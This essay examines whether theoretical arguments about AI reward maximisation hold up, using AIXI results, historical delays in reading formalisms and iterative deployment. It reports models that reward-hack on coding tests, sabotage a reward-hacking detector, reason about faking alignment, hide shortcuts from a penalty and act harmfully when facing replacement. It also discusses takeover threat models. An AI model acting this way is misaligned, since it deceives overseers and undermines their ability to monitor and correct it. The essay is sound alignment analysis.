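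The opposite conclusions come from different premises about the agent. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne assume that it forms hypotheses about what causes its reward, tests them by experiment and plans to get as much reward as it can. They describe nearly all their assumptions as contestable and discuss designs that might avoid the problem. Turner considers a network trained by policy gradients, a method that does not require the network to represent reward. He later added a note limiting the essay to methods of this kind, which do not plan with an explicit model of the world. The formula for expected reward does not resolve the disagreement, because it ranks policies by the reward they receive, whether or not the agent knows what reward is.

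A modern language model does not fit either description well. Developers train it with policy gradients, but it can also plan, and its training data includes a lot of text about reward and AI training.

### Cheating that spreads

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported an experiment on such a model in "Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL". They started with a pretrained model and described ways to cheat on programming tests, either in extra training documents or in its instructions. Then they trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because they allowed such cheating. One trick was to end the program early with a signal that means success, so that the tests appeared to pass.

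The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to misbehave in ways that earned no reward, much as models do after fine-tuning on insecure code. When the team asked it to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage a tool for detecting reward hacking in 12% of cases. It reasoned about pretending to be aligned in half of its responses to simple questions, such as what its goals were. Standard safety training with chat-like requests made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

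The most revealing comparison changed the training instructions but not the rewards. When the instructions said that cheating was acceptable in that setting, the model cheated as much as before, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%.

This comparison supports Turner's view that a reward function does not determine what a model comes to want, because the same rewards for the same cheating produced quite different models. But the experiment also gives some support to Cohen, Hutter and Osborne. A program that ends early to make its tests pass interferes, on a small scale, with the provision of its reward, and training made this behaviour more common. The robot in the tampering example stays honest only because it never tries to tamper. MacDiarmid and colleagues made sure their model would try, so their figures do not show how often ordinary training leads to the same result.

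Turner's account also fits Google's run with the misplaced penalty, in which the model learned to avoid the penalty by not mentioning its shortcuts.

### The ideal agent

Hutter had described the purest reward maximiser in 2000. His agent, AIXI, considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and rewards. A program q that is ℓ(q) bits long gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), so short programs count for more. AIXI follows the policy with the highest value of

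Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × (the policy's total reward if q is the world)

where the sum runs over all the programs. No computer can calculate this exactly, so AIXI is a standard to compare real agents with and not a design for one.

Hutter presented AIXI as the most intelligent agent possible. In support, he proved that it is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every computable world and better in at least one. Writers on AI risk then used AIXI as a model of what very capable AI might approach, and argued that AIXI would seize control of its reward channel.

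In 2015 Hutter and Jan Leike showed that every policy is Pareto optimal, even one that never does anything. For any policy and a rival that at some point acts differently, there is a history that both can reach and after which they choose different actions. A world can produce exactly this history, then forever give the maximum reward to an agent that takes the policy's action and nothing to one that does not. The policy does better than its rival in that world, which is computable because it needs only a finite record and one simple rule. So no rival can do at least as well in every computable world. Shah used the same device three years later when he constructed a utility function that rewards exactly what an agent already does.

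AIXI is the best agent on average across all worlds when worlds with shorter programs get more weight. But the length of a program depends on the programming language, and Leike and Hutter showed that an unlucky choice of language can make AIXI useless. Suppose the language gives 95% of the weight to a world that looks ordinary while the agent does nothing, but gives no reward ever again once it does anything else. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and doing nothing earns 0.1 per step. Any other action then has an expected reward of at most 0.05 per step, so AIXI does nothing. It never learns that the punishment is imaginary, because as long as it does nothing, it sees what it would see in an ordinary world.

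The choice of language matters much less for a system that only makes predictions than for an agent. A predictor sees the data whatever it believes, so it eventually corrects its errors, but an agent may avoid the actions that would prove it wrong.

Leike and Hutter found the gap fifteen years after Hutter introduced AIXI. They concluded that AIXI can still serve as a gold standard, but only relative to a choice of language. In 2016 they and two colleagues proved a stronger guarantee for a different agent, which picks one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts on it for a while and then picks again. On average, its performance approaches the best possible in every computable world. But the proof compares the agent with the best it could do from its current position, so the agent can do itself lasting damage while exploring and still meet the guarantee.

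### When an argument fails but its conclusion may be true

People can also read these results as more reassuring than they are. One of Shah's readers worried that others would take his post to mean that powerful systems are safe as long as they do not look like the usual picture of a maximiser. Shah explained that he meant only that the arguments for AI risk rest on intuitions rather than theorems, not that they are wrong. Anyone who knows Turner's essay only by its title might infer that models will not tamper with their rewards, but MacDiarmid and colleagues' model did. AIXI's possible laziness does not suggest that real agents will be passive, since that laziness depends on a prior that no developer would want.

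If an argument has a gap, it no longer supports its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true. Bell, for example, criticised von Neumann's proof against hidden-variable theories but later ruled out many of them himself.

The evidence on Omohundro's conclusion is mixed. Chess programs have long played far better than any human, and none is known to have resisted being switched off, but most of them can only choose moves. Language models that act as agents can do much more. In the tests by Li, Wichers and colleagues, a model often did something harmful when it discovered it might be replaced. It may have been imitating stories about AI instead of working out what would serve its goals, and the tests cannot distinguish between these explanations. Either way, the tests are better evidence that some AI systems resist replacement than anything yet derived from the expected utility theorem.

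## How far the historical cases bear on designers' intuitions today

Einstein, Dirac and Frege each misjudged something that followed from their own equations or axioms. One can use such cases to argue against trusting the people who design AI systems:

1. Expert authors have misjudged what simple formalisms imply, sometimes for decades.
2. Training objectives are no easier to read than those formalisms.
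3. Designers' intuitions about what a training objective implies therefore deserve little weight.

The first premise is true but too weak to support the conclusion. If experts misjudged one implication in a thousand, their intuitions would still be excellent. The conclusion follows only if such mistakes are common and designers are in at least as bad a position as the physicists were.

### The delays side by side

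| Implication | Formalism stated | Derivable | First derived | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical circuits can emit waves | 1865 | 1865 | About 1883 | About 1888 |
| Frege's axioms are inconsistent | 1893 | 1893 | About 1901 | 1902 |
| The geometry at the Schwarzschild radius is regular | 1915–16 | 1916 | 1933 | About 1960 |
| Exact plane gravitational waves need have no singularity | 1915 | By 1925 | 1925 | About 1960 |
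| Einstein's static universe is unstable | 1917 | 1917 | 1930 | 1931 |
| No device can copy an unknown quantum state | 1926–32 | 1932 | 1970 | Soon after 1982 |
| Dirac's equation requires an anti-electron | 1928 | 1928 | 1931 | Soon after 1932 |
| Von Neumann's proof leaves room for hidden variables | 1932 | 1932 | 1935 | After 1966 |
| An attacker can defeat the Needham–Schroeder protocol | 1978 | 1978 | 1995 | Soon after 1995 |
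| The usual policy gradient is not the gradient of the discounted return | 1999 | 1999 | 2014 | Gradually after 2014 |
| Every policy is Pareto optimal in AIXI's sense | 2000 | 2000 | 2015 | Soon after 2015 |
| Adam's convergence proof fails | 2014 | 2014 | 2018 | 2018 |
| GRPO's KL penalty has the wrong gradient | 2024 | 2024 | 2025 | Gradually after 2025 |

The dates when results became derivable are judgements, and several of the dates when they were accepted are approximate. In nearly every row, the necessary mathematical tools existed from the start, so a lack of mathematics does not explain the delays.

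In some cases, most of the delay came after somebody had published the right answer. Physicists took about 44 years to accept that the Schwarzschild radius is regular, 27 of them after Lemaître's paper. The right answer was in print for about 35 of the 45 years for plane waves, and for at least 31 of the 34 for von Neumann's proof. These cases mainly show how slowly a correct result can spread. The cases in which nobody derived the result for a long time are better evidence about intuition. Deriving the result took 38 years for the copying of quantum states, 18 for Maxwell's waves, 17 for the security protocol and 13 for the static universe.

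### Famous delays and forgotten successes

All these cases are known because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often experts go wrong. Norton's warning about hindsight also applies, since the list contains only beliefs that people later rejected.

Einstein also read his equations correctly many times, and quickly. In November 1915 he showed that they account for a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. Adam Brown, a physicist who leads a research team at Google DeepMind, described another success on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026. Before the theory was complete, Einstein had predicted that the Sun bends starlight by the same amount as in Newton's physics. The finished theory gave twice that amount, and a British eclipse expedition confirmed the new figure in 1919. Einstein got Mercury and starlight right within weeks of finding the equations, but he misread the Schwarzschild radius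 for decades. Nobody seems to have counted both the correct readings and the misreadings for any formalism, which one would have to do for Einstein's equations to find out how reliable his judgement was.

### What the data measure

One kind of systematic data that comes close to showing how long communities take to understand their formalisms is how long mathematical conjectures stay open. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, found reliable dates for 144 conjectures on Wikipedia's list, of which mathematicians had settled 60 by January 2012. The data roughly fit a constant 1% chance of a solution each year, which means an average wait of 100 years and a median of about 69. Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, used a similar list, updated in 2020, and estimated that half of all conjectures are still open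 after 117 years.

Hisano and Sornette are cautious about their result. The number of new conjectures has grown by about 2% a year, so most are too recent to have been solved after a long wait. Conjectures solved within a few years seldom become famous enough for such a list. Several other distributions fitted the data about equally well.

They also estimated a 41% chance that somebody would settle the P versus NP problem by 2024. This problem asks whether every question whose answer is easy to check is also easy to solve. The estimate appears to be 1 − e^(−0.53), the chance of a solution within 53 years of Stephen Cook stating the problem in 1971, assuming a constant 1% chance a year. But 41 of those years had already passed without a solution, and at the same rate the chance for the remaining 12 was only about 11%. The problem was still open in December 2026.

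Even perfect data on conjectures would not measure how well experts judge their own formalisms. A conjecture is a question somebody has already asked, but before Herbert, hardly anyone had asked whether quantum states could be copied. Mathematicians working on an open conjecture also know they lack a proof, while Einstein thought he understood the Schwarzschild radius.

The other kind of data is about papers that scientists ignore for years and then suddenly cite, known as sleeping beauties. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, scored 22 million papers. For each paper, they drew a straight line from its number of citations in the first year to the number in its peak year. The score is

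B = Σ (line − citations) / max(1, citations)

where the sum runs over the years up to the peak. If a paper has no citations for 50 years and then gets 100 in year 50, the line rises by 2 a year and

B = 2 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 49) = 2,450

A paper whose citations grow by the same number every year scores 0. The 1935 paper in which Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued that quantum mechanics is incomplete scores 2,258, and its citations began to rise sharply only in 1994.

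Ke and colleagues found no natural dividing line between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, and concluded that late recognition is not exceptional. Glänzel and Garfield (2004), in *The Myth of Delayed Recognition*, had called it rare, because they found that only 60 of 450,000 papers from 1980 were little cited for five years and highly cited in the next fifteen. The two results are compatible, because a continuous scale can have very few papers at the top. In Ke and colleagues' data, 99% of papers score below about 33 on their scale.

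But citations are a poor guide to what people understand. Bohr answered the 1935 paper within months, so physicists had not overlooked it. Few papers cited Wootters and Zurek's no-cloning theorem in its first ten years, though the result was in little doubt. For about 80% of the 1,000 papers with the highest scores, at least three quarters of the citations came from other disciplines, which suggests that a late surge in citations often means that another field has found a use for the work.

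The scores also miss papers that were never widely rediscovered, such as Park's from 1970. There are probably many of these. Anthony van Raan's *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) summarises his earlier finding that a deeply neglected paper becomes much less likely to attract attention the longer the neglect lasts. A formula that many people cite but misread, such as the policy gradient in the A3C paper, looks like an ordinary success. Neither dataset measures how often experts misjudge what a formalism implies.

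### How machine learning differs from physics

Designers can often test a belief in hours by fine-tuning a small model, while relativists waited decades for observations of strong gravity. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) found that OpenAI's model o3 eventually cheated in every run of one AI research task. Someone on an introductory course checked this in a one-week project, *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, and found that o3 cheated in 10 runs out of 10. Clearer instructions made no difference, but a different kind of instruction reduced the number to 3.

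More people are also looking for mistakes now. Few physicists studied general relativity between 1925 and 1955. In December 2025, more than 300 people attended a single workshop on AI alignment, according to *AI in 2025*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI.

AI systems can now do some of the derivations. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes a February 2026 challenge in which AI models had a week to solve ten research-level questions and solved more than half. Much larger results followed that year, including the computer-checked proofs about fluid flow. Brown thinks such models may also be less influenced by prior beliefs. In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Brown suggests that people had failed to disprove it because they believed it and did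 not want to waste time attacking it.

Training objectives are usually simpler than Einstein's equations, and designers have better tools. These advantages help most with questions that have a definite mathematical answer, such as whether a program computes the right gradient, so the second premise is too pessimistic about those questions.

Einstein's equations, together with a complete description of the starting conditions, determine how a star collapses. A training objective does not determine a trained model's behaviour in this way, so designers could understand the objective perfectly and still be wrong about the model. For example, the researchers who studied Ye and colleagues' misleading datasets were right only 63% of the time, not much better than guessing.

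In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, calls deep learning "largely an experimental science" and says that large training runs sometimes surprise their designers. He adds that there is no satisfactory theory of how models generalise, and he doubts that people can develop one soon without help from more powerful AI.

Models also change quickly, so a designer's knowledge of one model may not apply to the next, which can have different data and a different training method. Physicists who misread Schwarzschild's formula in 1921 could correct the mistake in 1960 because the formula was still the same. Brown says his students learn more about general relativity in ten weeks than Einstein understood after ten years, because others have already found the mistakes and simplified the ideas.

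### Whether only experience corrects a false consensus

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use history to argue that people cannot rely on theory alone to make a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human. In *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, on the website of their 2025 book, they recall that scholars agreed for centuries that the Sun goes round the Earth. They say the consensus changed only after Galileo's telescope had shown moons circling Jupiter. They think a hundred years and unlimited retries would probably be enough to solve the alignment problem. But they expect that people with three hundred years of theory and no chance to see what happens when an AI becomes radically smarter would settle on the wrong answer. They also expect that a failure would kill everyone, so nobody could learn from it.

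The example of Galileo is less clear than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. Jupiter's moons refuted the view that everything circles the Earth, but they were compatible with Tycho Brahe's system, in which the Sun circles the Earth and the other planets circle the Sun. Several of the errors in the table also ended without any new observation. Russell refuted Frege with a few lines of logic, Eddington proved on paper that the static universe is unstable, and Lowe found the attack on the protocol with a computer search. But these errors concerned what follows from a formalism. Whether a model will stay honest in a new situation is a question about the world, and on that question Yudkowsky and Soares have a much stronger case.

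Brown's remarks support them on this point. He calls general relativity an extreme example of how far theory can get without experiment, and says that physicists "got very, very lucky" with it. Einstein needed little more than the constant speed of light and the fact that all objects fall at the same rate. Physicists have tried to repeat this success ever since, usually with worse results. String theorists hope that only a few theories of gravity are mathematically consistent, which would let them find the right one by ruling out the others. In the physics of materials, Brown says, one often has to do the experiment. Machine learning is more like the physics of materials, because so many models are consistent with the objective.

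The argument from history applies to pessimists too. If nobody can tell from an objective what a model will do, nobody can be sure that it will do something catastrophic. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to the book, finds an AI takeover plausible but rejects Yudkowsky's argument that it is more than 98% likely. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), Soares expects models to acquire odd goals that were merely correlated with reward in training, and thinks that such goals would by default include nothing people value. He can predict this without knowing which goals a model will acquire, but only if nearly all the likely goals are bad, which historical mistakes cannot establish.

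### If there is no second try

Soares adds that a theory can pass every available test and still fail under new conditions, as Newton's mechanics did. For a satellite moving at 8 km per second, Newton's formula gives the kinetic energy correctly to about one part in two billion. At nine tenths of the speed of light, the true energy is more than three times what the formula gives. Soares thinks moving from a test to real power is a similar change in conditions. If someone is made mock dictator of a town to see whether they abuse their position, the townspeople can still stop them, so the test reveals little about what they would do with an army.

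One reader of his essay offered the Wright brothers as a counterexample. The brothers found that much of the published data on wings was wrong, so they made their own measurements and improved their gliders step by step. On this account, they could work out how to steer only once they had a glider good enough to steer.

In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines what it means to have only one try. Sipping from a new bottle of water is in a sense a first critical try, since the water might contain a deadly poison, but this is so unlikely that nobody worries about it. People have also succeeded at difficult things the first time. Engineers landed astronauts on the Moon on the first attempt because they had learned enough from safer but sufficiently similar tests.

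In Carlsmith's analysis, the critical moment comes when one or more AI systems could take over if they tried. Before then, developers can learn from smaller failures, for example by catching a model in an unsuccessful attempt. The serious worry is that a model might behave well in tests to mislead the people running them. The history of physics is little help in judging how likely this is, because equations don't try to mislead the people who study them.

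### The case for learning from each model

Many developers accept that they cannot predict everything and conclude that they should learn from each model before building the next. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues for iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of gradually more capable systems and studying how people use them. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* compares alignment to a child's first game of bowling, in which an unaided throw will probably miss but bumpers along the gutters keep the ball on course. It argues that developers should concentrate on detecting and correcting a misaligned model, even if they cannot get alignment right the first time.

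OpenAI gave an example in July 2026 in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*. Employees who tried out a model built for long tasks saw failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and added monitoring, then restored limited access. The process worked as its advocates say it should, in a case where the failures were visible and small enough to correct.

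Jan Leike of Anthropic makes the most detailed case in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). Early in 2025, models that had undergone a lot of reinforcement learning were cheating and lying so often that he wrote a worried internal memo, which he now says "didn't age well". Anthropic measures alignment by having one AI system try to provoke bad behaviour while another judges the result. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) was much better aligned than the models released in May, and Claude Opus 4.5 (November) was better still. Simple changes to the training data had large effects.

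Leike's memo shows that designers' intuitions can also be too pessimistic. But Kutasov and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.5 in situations unlike its training data and found that part of the improvement was narrower than it looked.

Leike also grants that alignment is still "on easy mode" while people can understand what models write, and that nobody has solved the problem for models whose work people cannot follow. He hopes that AI systems as capable as human researchers will solve it. A commenter on his essay objects that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes. If copies of one model did most of the research, they might all make the same mistake, with no one like Robertson or Klein to point it out.

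Iteration also depends on seeing what went wrong. OpenAI does this mainly by reading a model's written reasoning, a method that Pachocki reports is gradually becoming less reliable. In September 2026 he wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. OpenAI calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

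### Reward hacking as a successful prediction

Designers have sometimes foreseen a problem years in advance. In 2008 Omohundro described a chess robot that changes its own win counter. In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues named reward hacking as one of five practical research problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Reward hacking became increasingly evident in leading models in early and mid 2025.

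This could be another selection effect, since people remember the warnings that came true. The 2016 list is fairly good evidence because all five items were fixed in advance. Two of the others were how to supervise a system when checking its work takes a lot of effort, and how a system behaves in situations unlike its training. Leike and Pachocki describe both as unsolved today. But researchers already knew of simple examples of both in 2016, so the predictions were less risky than Dirac's.

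The prediction about reward hacking was also easier than most because it did not say which trick a model would find. To make it, a designer needs to know only that the scoring has some weakness and that the search is wide. If one in every 10,000 possible solutions to a task gets full marks by cheating, a system that tries 100 solutions at random has a 1% chance of finding one, but a system that tries 100,000 will almost certainly find one. METR found cheating over 43 times as common in one set of tasks as in another, perhaps because the models could see the whole scoring function in the first set.

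Designers are much worse at predicting the particular form a failure will take. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report from MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, retells how several versions of ChatGPT kept bringing up goblins and gremlins. OpenAI had built a reward model, a program that scores answers during training, to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality. The reward model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures, so the trained models mentioned them more often, and OpenAI then used some of their answers to train further models.
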